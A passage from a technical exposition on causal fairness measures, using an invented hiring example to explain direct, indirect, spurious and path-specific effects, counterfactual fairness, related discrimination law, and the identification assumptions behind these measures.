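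A more serious weakness of the total effect is that opposite effects can cancel. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, employees of one gender perform one unit better on average, and the company pays the other gender one unit more for the same performance. Changing an employee's gender would then leave the salary unchanged, so the total effect is zero for every employee, although the company sets pay by gender.

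### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

To separate the recruiters' preference from the effect of education, we have to change the group that recruiters respond to while keeping education unchanged. One way is to give everyone the same education, for example by supposing that nobody has a degree. This gives the controlled direct effect, P(Y = 1 | do(a1, w, z)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a0, w, z)). In the hiring example it is 0.10 for every combination of region and degree. If recruiters preferred a1 only among graduates, however, the effect would differ between graduates and everyone else, and we would need a rule for combining the two values.

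The usual solution is to let each person keep the education she would have had as a member of a0. Her outcome is then the nested counterfactual Y_{a1,W_a0}, which is easiest to compute from the inside out:

1. Set A to a0 and compute whether she gets a degree. This is W_a0.
2. Keep that result fixed.
3. Set A to a1 in the equation for Y, insert the degree result from the first step, and compute the hiring decision.

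The applicant from the first section has U_W = 0.42 and U_Y = 0.30 and comes from region 0. As a member of a0, she gets no degree. If the recruiters treat her as a member of a1 but she still has no degree, her hiring threshold is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. Her U_Y is above it, so they reject her. We already know they would hire her if she had been a member of a1 all along, because she would then have had a degree, so the effect of group membership on her depends entirely on education.

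Plečko and Bareinboim point out that a nested counterfactual cannot be realized in the world, since A has two values at once. It is easier to interpret for people who really belong to a0. Their education as members of a0 is simply their actual education, so Y_{a1,W_a0} is the outcome when a recruiter receives their real file with only the group entry changed. This is the signal manipulation that Weinberger describes.

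Zhang and Bareinboim therefore define the effects for a given group instead of the whole population. For members of a0, and with all signs positive when a1 does better, they are:

- direct effect: P(Y_{a1,W_a0} = 1 | a0) − P(Y_a0 = 1 | a0)
- indirect effect: P(Y_a1 = 1 | a0) − P(Y_{a1,W_a0} = 1 | a0)
- spurious effect: P(Y_a1 = 1 | a1) − P(Y_a1 = 1 | a0)

In the hiring example, they lead from one observed hiring rate to the other.

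| Applicants | Recruiters treat them as | Education as in | Hired per 1,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | a0 | a0 | 242 | |
| a0 | a1 | a0 | 342 | +100 (direct) |
| a0 | a1 | a1 | 422 | +80 (indirect) |
| a1 | a1 | a1 | 458 | +36 (spurious) |

So 0.216 = 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.036. The last step compares two sets of people whom the recruiters treat alike and who have had the same educational opportunities for their region. They differ only in where they come from: 60 percent of a1 comes from region 1, against 40 percent of a0. Coming from region 1 raises the chance of being hired by 0.18, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.08 runs through degrees, and 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036. (That region and group both have a total effect of 0.18 is an accident of the invented coefficients.)

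The three parts add up to the gap for any equations, because each step begins where the previous one ended. Zhang and Bareinboim call this the causal explanation formula. Plecko and Bareinboim later used it to study classifiers, with the groups in the same order as here.

The sizes of the direct and indirect parts can still depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a degree added 0.5 to the hiring chances of a1 and 0.4 to those of a0. Moving a member of a0 to a1 would then raise her chances by 0.238 on average. If we change the recruiters' treatment first, 0.138 of this is direct and 0.10 indirect. If we change education first, 0.158 is direct and 0.08 indirect. The difference of 0.02 arises only when both change, and we can't determine from the data which path it belongs to.

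In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, this interaction is very large. Changing only the direct path lowered the probability of a positive decision by 0.81, and changing only the indirect path lowered it by 0.80. Changing both left it almost unchanged. The observed gap was under 0.01, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have missed both effects.

Effects of opposite sign can offset each other. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small hiring table in which the direct effect is one sixth against women and the spurious effect is one sixth in their favor. The survey also notes that the indirect effect is limited because it combines paths people consider fair with paths they consider unfair.

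### Justified and unjustified paths

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* addresses this limitation by separating mediators that have an objective justification from those that don't. In its example, a bank decides on loans, and race affects both an applicant's income and her zip code. The bank can justify refusing a loan because of low income, but not because of zip code, which mostly reflects the area's racial makeup. Using a neighborhood in this way is called redlining, and the paper calls any mediator without such a justification a redlining attribute.

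The measure is a path-specific effect. For a chosen set of causal paths π,

PE_π = P(Y = 1 | do(a1 along π, a0 along all other paths)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a0)).

If π contains only race → loan, the result is the expected change in approvals if someone told the bank that its applicants from the disadvantaged group belonged to the other one. For indirect discrimination, π contains every path that passes through a redlining attribute. The path race → zip code → income → loan therefore counts as discriminatory, even though the bank looks only at income. An analyst who thinks income is always a fair criterion would have to choose a different π.

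Other researchers also used path-specific effects. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) used them to constrain predictions. According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Chiappa (2019) used them to measure how much discriminatory mechanisms contribute along particular paths.

The hiring example has just one mediator, so the only decision is whether the path through the degree counts as discriminatory. If the job requires a degree, only the direct path is discriminatory and the answer is 0.10. If a degree is useless for the job, the answer is 0.18. According to the paper, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the effect of both together when an analyst measures each from the same starting point. For example, if the woman from region 0 had a U_Y of 0.50 instead of 0.30, she would be rejected with either change alone: the threshold is 0.15 if she is treated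 as a member of a1 without a degree, and 0.45 if she is given a degree as a member of a0. With both changes, the threshold is 0.55 and she gets the job.

Path-specific effects match how people argue about discrimination better than the total effect does, since most disputes are about whether some criterion is legitimate. But the analyst has to decide which criteria are legitimate before calculating anything, so two analysts who disagree about this can honestly report effects of 0.10 and 0.18 from the same data and the same graph.

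### Counterfactual fairness

All these measures are averages over a population or a group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion for individuals. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with given attributes, the distribution of predictions would be the same had that person belonged to the other group. For a member of a0 with region z and degree w, this means

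P(Ŷ_a0 = y | a0, z, w) = P(Ŷ_a1 = y | a0, z, w),

with the same requirement for members of a1. To check it, one carries out three steps, which can be illustrated by the classifier h, which hires applicants whose hiring probability is at least one half. Take an a0 applicant from region 0 without a degree.

The first step, abduction, is to infer what we can about her hidden factors. In her group and region, people get a degree if U_W is below 0.3. She has no degree, so her U_W is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The second step, action, is to set her group to a1. The third, prediction, is to recompute everything that depends on the group. As a member of a1 she would have a degree if her U_W were below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percent. The classifier hires a1 applicants from region 0 if they have a degree and rejects them otherwise. She would therefore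 have a 29 percent chance of being hired as a member of a1 but has no chance as a member of a0, so h is not counterfactually fair.

The order of the steps matters. If we first set everyone's group to a1 and then selected people without a degree, we would be looking at different people. Silva (2024) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that such a comparison is not a causal effect, because the same person would generally not have the same education in both cases.

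The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. In the hiring example, the only such input is region. A designer can also use estimates of the hidden factors, but making those estimates can require race as an input. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars, and members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses only the color of the car overcharges this group. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both color and race can work out how much of the preference for red is due to aggression, and its prediction is counterfactually fair.

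The main objection to counterfactual fairness is that its basic form treats every effect of the protected attribute as unacceptable, including effects through qualifications that a job requires. Kusner and colleagues mention path-specific variants as a remedy. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, adds an objection he considers more fundamental. If a business owner faces prejudice from local customers, her business is more likely to fail. A counterfactually fair prediction of default does not lower that risk, and if she defaults, she is left with the debt. He thinks institutions should share such losses, for example through public funds, but concedes that no predictor can bring this about.

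### One definition that covers the causal effects

Zhang and Wu had already classified discrimination by whether it is direct or indirect and by whether it concerns a system, a group or an individual. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turned this classification into a formula. The path-specific counterfactual effect has two settings: the set of paths π along which the change of group is passed on, and a set of facts o about the people concerned:

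PCE_π(a1, a0 | o) = P(Y = 1 with a1 along π and a0 elsewhere | o) − P(Y_a0 = 1 | o).

A predictor is fair in this sense if the effect is zero or, with a tolerance τ, at most τ in absolute value. The definition was written for predictors, but it applies equally well to the recruiters' decisions.

| Notion | Facts o | Paths π | Value for the recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | none | all causal paths | 0.18 |
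| Direct discrimination | none, or A | A→Y | 0.10 |
| Indirect discrimination | none, or A | paths through redlining attributes | 0.08 if the degree is one, otherwise 0 |
| Individual direct discrimination | A, Z and W | A→Y | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual fairness | A, Z and W | all causal paths | 0.10 to 0.26 |

The last row has a range because the effect differs from person to person. An a0 applicant with a degree would still have one as a member of a1, so she would gain only the 0.10 from the recruiters' preference. An a0 applicant without a degree might have had one as a member of a1, so her expected gain is larger, at 0.214 in region 0 and 0.26 in region 1. The average gain across all a0 applicants is 0.18.

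Wu and colleagues also identified a combination that nobody had studied, individual indirect discrimination. For an a0 applicant from region 0 without a degree, it is 2/7 × 0.4, or about 0.114, which is what she loses on average because her group had worse access to education. The scheme omits the spurious effect because it does not run along a causal path.

### Different equations behind the same averages

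Measures for narrower groups can detect discrimination that averages out to zero across a population. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that prefers men among its younger applicants and women among its older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect in the whole population is zero. The effect for women alone is positive, because most of the women who apply are young.

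Sometimes no recorded variable separates the people who gain from those who lose. Let U be a fair coin in two models of a decision Y. In the first, Y = U. In the second, Y = U XOR A, so Y equals U for members of a0 and the opposite of U for members of a1.

| Coin U | First model: Y_a0, Y_a1 | Second model: Y_a0, Y_a1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Half of each group gets a positive decision in both models, and the total effect is zero in both. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would find no difference between the groups. Yet in the second model everyone's outcome depends on their group. This would happen if the employer sent each file at random to one of two recruiters, one of whom hires only members of a1 and the other only members of a0. If we knew which recruiter read each file, we would see an effect of +1 for the first recruiter and −1 for the second.

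The second model also satisfies the formula for counterfactual fairness, because the formula compares probabilities given the observed attributes, and both are one half. For such reasons Plečko and Bareinboim question whether counterfactual fairness is really an individual criterion, which would require Y_a0(u) = Y_a1(u) for each u. Silva replies that he and his co-authors considered this stricter version and rejected it as pointless, since the two versions differ only in "essentially useless scenarios". For them to differ, somebody would have to build a predictor that uses a separate random number for each group. This is a good answer for predictors, whose designers control the randomness, but it is less convincing for human recruiters, who may well have opposite prejudices.

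Including the outcome among the known facts distinguishes the two models. For a member of a0 whom the recruiters rejected, the probability that they would have hired her as a member of a1 is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Wu and colleagues' definition allows conditioning on the outcome, but the data do not determine this probability, which is a problem of identification.

The hiring example depends on its equations in the same way. It assumes that one hidden factor, U_W, decides whether a person gets a degree in either group. Suppose instead that there are two unrelated factors, one for life as a member of a0 and one for life as a member of a1, because the person would have had different schools and teachers. The employer's records and the total effect stay the same. But an a0 applicant from region 0 with a degree would now have only an even chance of having one as a member of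 a1. Her probability of being hired as a member of a1 would average 0.35, compared with 0.45 as a member of a0. Her effect changes from +0.10 to −0.10, so the same records are consistent with her group membership having hurt her or helped her.

### Whether counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity

Demographic parity means that a predictor selects the same share of each group, so the risk difference is zero. Checking it doesn't require a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity. If they are right, building a causal model and inferring hidden factors is unnecessary.

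They offer a proof in each direction. The first shows that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. It assumes that the hidden factors are independent of the protected attribute, which they say is true in all the causal models they know of. If this holds, changing a person's group does not change her distribution of predictions, and averaging over each group gives equal shares of each prediction. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley admissions example without confounding. A test that rejects demographic parity then also rejects counterfactual fairness.

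With confounding, a counterfactually fair predictor can still hire the two groups at different rates. In the hiring example, a predictor that hires everyone born in region 1 and nobody else is counterfactually fair, since changing an applicant's group does not change where she was born. It hires 60 percent of group a1 and 40 percent of group a0.

The other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness, is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the estimated hidden factor, and define a new predictor that returns this factor. Changing the group leaves the factor unchanged, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Silva objects that calling a number a hidden factor does not make it a cause. The proof works only in a causal model made up for the purpose, and the real mechanism may be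 different.

His counterexample uses a test score X that is normally distributed in each group. The predictor is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds the average of her own group. It has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between the scores that the same person would get in the two groups. A member of a0 who scores one standard deviation above her group's average has a prediction of 1. If she belonged to a1, her prediction would be ρ on average, with variance 1 − ρ². It would be certain to stay at 1 only if ρ = 1, so the predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if ρ = 1. Nobody can measure ρ, even with an experiment, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

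Silva's argument is convincing, and Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate it. They acknowledge an earlier result that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given, and say their own theorem covers the case where one may choose the model. But someone who wants to know whether a classifier discriminates is not free to choose the causal model. Their criticism is stronger against how people use counterfactual fairness in practice. If an analyst assumes no confounding and a single hidden factor that shifts everyone's score equally, demographic parity and counterfactual fairness can coincide, and the causal model then adds little beyond its assumptions.

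### How the measures relate to the law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to the direct effect and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious effects. Business necessity then corresponds to choosing which mediators and confounders are justified. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects each to be zero unless the effect's pathway is in the business necessity set. If the employer can justify using both degree and region, only the direct effect of 0.10 violates this requirement.

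The correspondence between direct effects and disparate treatment is useful but loose. In US law, disparate treatment requires intent, which a direct effect does not establish. Conversely, an employer who rejects certain postcodes to keep out members of a0 commits disparate treatment, although the effect runs through a mediator, postcode. Similarly, the European Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to employ a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. In a causal graph, pregnancy would be a mediator between sex and hiring, so the effect would be indirect.

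The causal measures also treat the protected attribute as the cause, whereas a US plaintiff claiming disparate impact has to show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The recruiters' preference for degrees, for example, adds 0.4 to an applicant's chances, and 62 percent of a1 have a degree compared with 38 percent of a0, so this practice accounts for 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096 of the gap. This is more than the indirect effect of 0.08 because it includes 0.016 from the regional difference in education. The full gap of 0.216 consists of 0.10 from the preference for a1, 0.096 from the preference for degrees and 0.02 from the preference for region 1. A court would probably want these numbers, but none of the standard causal measures gives the second or third.

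The law does not set a threshold either. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* attributes its threshold of τ = 0.05 to Britain's 1975 sex discrimination legislation. The Act referred to a "considerably smaller" proportion of women who could comply with a requirement, but gave no number.

Zhang and Bareinboim also tried to formalize the legal principle that affirmative action must be "narrowly tailored". They propose that a direct preference for the disadvantaged group may offset the remaining indirect and spurious gap but not exceed it. For the employer, the limit would be 0.08 + 0.036 = 0.116. US courts have since become much less receptive to such preferences. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An employer who followed the formula today would risk a claim of disparate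 treatment from members of a1.

In the United States, liability for disparate impact in employment comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. The order cannot repeal the Act, so employees can still sue, but in 2026 they can expect little help from the federal government. An employer worried only about federal enforcement would therefore concentrate on the direct effect, while one worried about private lawsuits also has to examine the other paths.

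EU law recognizes both direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination counterfactually, by how another person "would be" treated in a comparable situation, and does not require intent. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of recruitment software, among other things, to examine training data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, but it does not prescribe a causal or a statistical measure.

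## From causal measure to observable data: the identification assumptions

The employer's files record what happened to each applicant, but not what would have happened to her as a member of the other group. Every measure in the previous section except the risk difference depends on these unrecorded outcomes. An analyst can compute those measures from the files only by making assumptions.

Two small models show why. In the first, A is a fair coin and Y = A. In the second, U is a hidden fair coin, A = U and Y = U. In both models, half the applicants belong to a1 and all of them get the job, while the other half belong to a0 and none of them do. In the first model, everyone would get the job under do(a1) and nobody would under do(a0), so the total effect is 1. In the second, changing A does not change U or Y, so the total effect is 0. Data on more applicants would not distinguish the models,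 because A and Y have the same joint distribution in both.

Plečko and Bareinboim call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed variables. Assuming that A and Y have no hidden common cause rules out the second model, so the answer is 1. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, which they also cite, the observed distribution alone almost never determines the counterfactual one.

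### What the assumptions rule out

The first assumption is that the graph has no cycles. This rules out feedback, for example if members of a0 stop studying because they see that employers rarely hire them, so hiring and degrees affect each other. A single snapshot of the files cannot reveal a cycle, because every distribution fits some acyclic graph. Dated records can reveal one, and they also make it possible to remove the cycle by treating last year's hiring and this year's degrees as separate variables. All the formulas below need this assumption because they work through the variables from causes to effects.

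The assumption that the hidden factors are independent is much harder to defend. It means that nothing outside the model affects more than one of its variables. The simplest violation is the bow graph, in which an arrow runs from A to Y and a two-headed arrow also joins them. Both coin models fit this graph, so the total effect is not identifiable in it.

The effect of a hidden common cause on identification depends on which two variables it affects. The standard fairness model already allows one for A and Z, and Plečko and Bareinboim examine the five other pairs. If W and Y share a hidden cause, the direct and indirect effects can't be identified from the data, but the total and spurious effects still can. For any of the other four pairs, none of the measures can be identified. An analyst can sometimes make them identifiable by splitting Z or W into its individual variables, because a missing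 arrow between two of these may supply the information that was lacking. This doesn't help if the hidden cause affects A and Y.

The case of W and Y is easy to build from the hiring equations. Suppose the recruiters never look at degrees. They respond to family connections, which also help people get a degree, and they apply a more lenient standard to members of a1. To write this down, we replace W in the equation for Y with the condition that produces W:

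Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.05 + 0.1A + 0.1Z + 0.4D, where D = 1 if U_W < 0.3 + 0.2A + 0.2Z.

D equals W for every applicant in either group, so the files and everyone's outcomes under do(a0) and do(a1) stay the same. The total effect is still 0.18, but all of it is now direct because a degree no longer influences hiring. The original equations give 0.10 direct and 0.08 indirect. The employer cannot tell from its files which model is right. To find out, it would have to change some applicants' degrees at random and see whether the recruiters react.

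Zhang, Wu and Wu also assume that nothing causes A. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* calls this reasonable because a protected attribute is "always an inherent nature of an individual". The employer's data count against the assumption because the two groups differ in where they were born. A person's group does not determine her birthplace, so something must connect group and birthplace. Finding no such difference would be less conclusive evidence for the assumption, because the groups might differ in something the files omit. Only the analyst who wants to read the risk difference as a causal effect needs this assumption, since the others can adjust for Z.

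Positivity means that both groups occur wherever the analysis compares them. For the total effect, each region must have applicants from both groups. The direct effect requires more, because it compares applicants with the same region and education. If every a1 applicant from region 0 had a degree, the 420 a0 applicants from that region without a degree would have no counterparts. We could still compute the total effect, but we could not learn from the files how recruiters treat a1 applicants from region 0 without a degree. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that researchers have paid a fair amount of attention to positivity for total effects but not for mediated ones. This is unfortunate because positivity is the one assumption an analyst can largely check by counting, although an empty cell may also result from a small sample.

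Finally, the graph must be correct. Data can contradict the independences that a detailed graph implies, but the standard fairness model implies none, so data cannot contradict it in this way. However, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the direction of arrows inside Z or inside W makes no difference to the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects, whether for the population, for one group or for people with the same Z. The effects do depend on which variables are in Z and which are in W.

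### The truncated factorization

If the graph is acyclic and the hidden factors are independent, we can write the effect of an intervention in terms of observed frequencies. The derivation has four steps.

1. List the variables so that causes come before effects. In the hiring example the order is Z, A, W, Y. By the rules of probability, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on all the variables before it.
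2. Simplify each factor. A variable depends only on its parents and its own hidden factor, and that factor is independent of everything earlier in the list. So only the parents matter, and P(v) = Π P(v_i | pa_i).
3. Apply do(a). The intervention replaces the equation for A and leaves the others alone. Each remaining factor describes one of those other equations, so it stays the same, with A = a wherever A appears as a parent. The factor for A disappears.
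4. Add up over all variables except A and Y.

The result is the truncated factorization formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ Π P(v_i | pa_i), with the product over all variables except A, and with A = a.

For the employer, the full product is P(z) P(a | z) P(w | a, z) P(y | a, z, w). Removing the second factor gives

P(Y = 1 | do(a)) = Σ_{z,w} P(z) P(w | a, z) P(Y = 1 | a, z, w).

All the factors on the right are frequencies in the files. For a1, region 0 contributes 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.175 and region 1 contributes 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.65) = 0.265, for a total of 0.44. The same calculation for a0 gives 0.26.

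### When the risk difference is the total effect

Zhang and colleagues use this formula to prove that the total effect equals the risk difference if the model is Markovian and A has no parent (their Proposition 1).

Let X_1, …, X_m be all the observed variables other than A and Y. Since A has no parent, its factor in the full product is simply P(a). The probability of belonging to group a and getting the job is therefore

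P(Y = 1, a) = P(a) × Σ_x P(Y = 1 | pa_Y) Π P(x_i | pa_i),

where A = a wherever it appears among the parents. Dividing both sides by P(a) turns the left side into P(Y = 1 | a) and removes P(a) from the right. What remains on the right is exactly the truncated factorization for P(Y = 1 | do(a)). So P(Y = 1 | a) = P(Y = 1 | do(a)) for each group, and subtracting a0 from a1 gives

P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a0)) = P(Y = 1 | a1) − P(Y = 1 | a0).

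When an employer meets these conditions, the causal measure equals the difference between two hiring rates, which analysts were calculating long before causal graphs existed. The causal model adds a statement of when that difference is causal. Someone who disputes the result now has to point to a cause of A, or to a hidden variable that affects both A and another variable, and can't just object that correlation is not causation.

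The proposition also holds under weaker conditions than the ones in the proof. If A depends only on its own hidden factor, and this factor is independent of all the others, then the two groups differ only in A and its consequences, like the two arms of a randomized experiment. The proposition still holds if family connections affect both degrees and hiring, and the analyst does not need to know how the remaining variables influence one another.

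### Adjusting for region

The invented employer fails the condition that nothing causes A, because region appears in the equation for A. Its risk difference is 0.216 and its total effect 0.18. To recover the second number from the files, we add up the truncated factorization over W. Since Σ_w P(w | a, z) P(Y = 1 | a, z, w) is just P(Y = 1 | a, z), the degree drops out:

P(Y = 1 | do(a)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | a, z) P(z).

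This is called adjustment for Z. The analyst compares the groups within each region, then averages the results, weighting each region by its share of the whole population.

| Region | a0: applicants | a0: hired | a1: applicants | a1: hired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 102 (17%) | 400 | 140 (35%) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 400 | 140 (35%) | 600 | 318 (53%) | 0.18 |

Half of all applicants come from each region, so the adjusted hiring rates are (0.35 + 0.53)/2 = 0.44 for a1 and (0.17 + 0.35)/2 = 0.26 for a0. The unadjusted rates weight the same four rates by the share of each group that comes from each region, which gives 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.53 = 0.458 for a1 and 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.242 for a0.

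The formula is the same if region and group share a hidden cause and neither affects the other, as in the analyst's earlier graph. In either case, the employer could compute the total effect without data on education. It does need data on region and on any other variable that affects hiring and is linked to group for reasons other than the effects of group membership. If a1 families in both regions had better business contacts for such reasons, the 0.18 would include the benefit of those contacts, and the employer could not tell from the table.

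### The nested counterfactual

The direct effect compares the observed hiring rate of a0 applicants with the rate they would have if recruiters treated them as members of a1 but their education stayed the same. Under the standard fairness model, we can derive the second rate as follows.

1. Split the a0 applicants by region: P(Y_{a1,W_a0} = 1 | a0) = Σ_z P(Y_{a1,W_a0} = 1 | a0, z) P(z | a0).
2. Split them again by the education they have as members of a0. Among those with W_a0 = w, the nested outcome is simply Y_{a1,w}, so each term becomes Σ_w P(Y_{a1,w} = 1, W_a0 = w | a0, z).
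3. Assume that Y_{a1,w} and W_a0 are independent among people with the same region and group. The joint probability then splits into a product, P(Y_{a1,w} = 1 | a0, z) × P(W_a0 = w | a0, z).
4. Replace both factors with observed frequencies. For a member of a0, W_a0 is the education in her file, so the second factor is P(w | a0, z). Without hidden confounding, the first factor is the hiring rate of a1 applicants with the same region and education, P(Y = 1 | a1, z, w).

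Together, the steps give

P(Y_{a1,W_a0} = 1 | a0) = Σ_{z,w} P(Y = 1 | a1, z, w) P(w | a0, z) P(z | a0).

The formula applies the hiring rates of a1 to the 1,000 applicants from a0, as they are spread over the four combinations of region and degree. This gives 420 × 0.15 + 180 × 0.55 + 200 × 0.25 + 200 × 0.65 = 342 hires. The recruiters actually hired 242 of these applicants, so the direct effect is (342 − 242) / 1,000 = 0.10.

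For the indirect effect we also need P(Y_a1 = 1 | a0), which is Σ_z P(Y = 1 | a1, z) P(z | a0) = 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.422. Together with 0.342 and the observed 0.458, this gives the same indirect and spurious effects as in the previous section, so we can compute the whole decomposition of the gap from the employer's files.

### Independence across two worlds

The third step in this derivation is the doubtful one, because it assumes that Y_{a1,w} and W_a0 are independent. Y_{a1,w} is what happens to someone whom recruiters treat as a member of a1, and W_a0 is the education she gets as a member of a0. Researchers call this a cross-world assumption because no single intervention on group membership produces both quantities.

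An artificial example shows that the assumption can fail undetectably. The example omits region and uses four independent fair coins, R, S, Q and T, each with value 0 or 1. Each person would have a degree as a member of a0 if R = 1, and as a member of a1 if S = 1. Members of a0 get the job if Q = 1. The two models differ only in how recruiters treat members of a1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
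| A member of a1 gets the job if | W = R | W = T |
| Share hired under do(a1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share hired under do(a1, w), for either w | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share hired with treatment as a1 and education as a0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Direct effect | 1/2 | 0 |

In both models, half of the people with a degree get the job, and so do half of those without one. An experimenter who could assign group, education or both would get the same results from both models. But in the first model, a person who keeps her a0 education has W = R, so recruiters who treat her as a member of a1 always hire her. The formula gives a hiring probability of one half, which is correct only for the second model.

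The Markovian assumption excludes the first model, because R enters the equations for both W and Y. It therefore implies cross-world independence, which experiments on A and W cannot confirm. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that such experiments reveal the separate distributions of Y_{a1,w} and W_a0, but not their joint distribution. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* concludes that researchers can neither enforce cross-world independence by experiment nor refute it with data.

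Background knowledge doesn't establish whether the cross-world independence assumption holds either. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example from epidemiology in which the assumption fails even though the treatment affects none of the variables that confound the mediator and outcome. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still describes it as the most controversial of the independence assumptions behind direct and indirect effects.

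For hiring, an experiment on an additional variable partly solves this problem. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses the counterfactual mediator, an interface that an experimenter can manipulate and through which one mechanism receives its information about a cause. In signal manipulation, the application is this interface, so the recruiters' decisions on altered a0 applications are a direct sample of Y_{a1,W_a0}. In Model 1, the recruiters would hire all of these applicants, which would make the formula's failure obvious. The method works only if the recruiters learn about group membership solely from the altered entry, so it would fail if they could also infer it from an accent at the interview. Still, the direct effect seems easier to measure in hiring than in medicine, where nobody can give a patient a drug's direct effect separately from its effect on blood pressure.

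### Paths that share a mediator

With several mediators, a path-specific effect may not be identifiable even in a Markovian model. Suppose the files also record whether an applicant lives in a postcode that recruiters favor, V. A degree helps people get the job directly and also helps them afford such a postcode. The employer can justify its interest in degrees but not in postcodes, so it wants to measure the effect along A → W → V → Y without the effect along A → W → Y.

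Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when such an effect is identifiable. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* states their condition, the recanting witness criterion. For a set of paths π, a variable is a recanting witness if

- a path from A to this variable is part of a path in π,
- a path from this variable to Y is part of a path in π, and
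- another path from this variable to Y is not part of any path in π.

In a Markovian model, the data determine the effect along π if and only if there is no recanting witness. Here the degree, W, is a recanting witness because π includes A → W → V → Y but not W → Y. Wu and colleagues call the corresponding figure the kite graph, since one line leads to the witness and two routes lead from it.

The reason lies in how we compute the effect. The usual procedure sorts the children of A, the variables it affects directly, into two sets. Those that begin a path in π get the value a1 in the truncated factorization, and the rest get a0. Here the only child of A is the degree, which begins one path in π and one path outside it, so it would have to go into both sets. The postcode would have to depend on the degree the applicant would have as a member of a1, while the recruiters' decision would have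 to depend on the degree she would have as a member of a0.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the two degrees are correlated. Suppose that 30 percent of applicants from region 0 have a degree as members of a0 and 50 percent would have one as members of a1. Suppose also that 80 percent of people with a degree live in a favored postcode, as do 20 percent of people without one. For simplicity, we assume that group membership has no other effects and that recruiters hire 10 percent of applicants with neither a degree nor a favored postcode, 20 percent of those with only a degree, 30 percent of those with only a favored postcode and 80 percent of those with both.

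If one hidden factor determines a person's education in either group, everyone with a degree as a member of a0 would also have one as a member of a1. The hiring rate then rises from 0.302 to 0.326, an effect of +0.024. If instead having a degree as a member of a0 is independent of having one as a member of a1, some people lose the degree that got them their postcode while the recruiters still see the old one. The hiring rate then falls to 0.290, an effect of −0.012. The data are the same in both cases, so they do not determine whether the path raises or lowers the hiring rate.

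Some effects avoid the problem. The direct path never has a recanting witness, because it has no variable in the middle, and A → W → Y has none if the degree is the only mediator. If group membership also affected postcodes directly, for example through housing discrimination, the path A → V → Y would skip the degree, and its effect would be identifiable from the hiring rates in a0 and the postcodes in a1 at each level of education. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, show how to compute this kind of effect even when nobody recorded the witness. Their method needs two proxies that are informative enough about the witness. If all three variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the witness.

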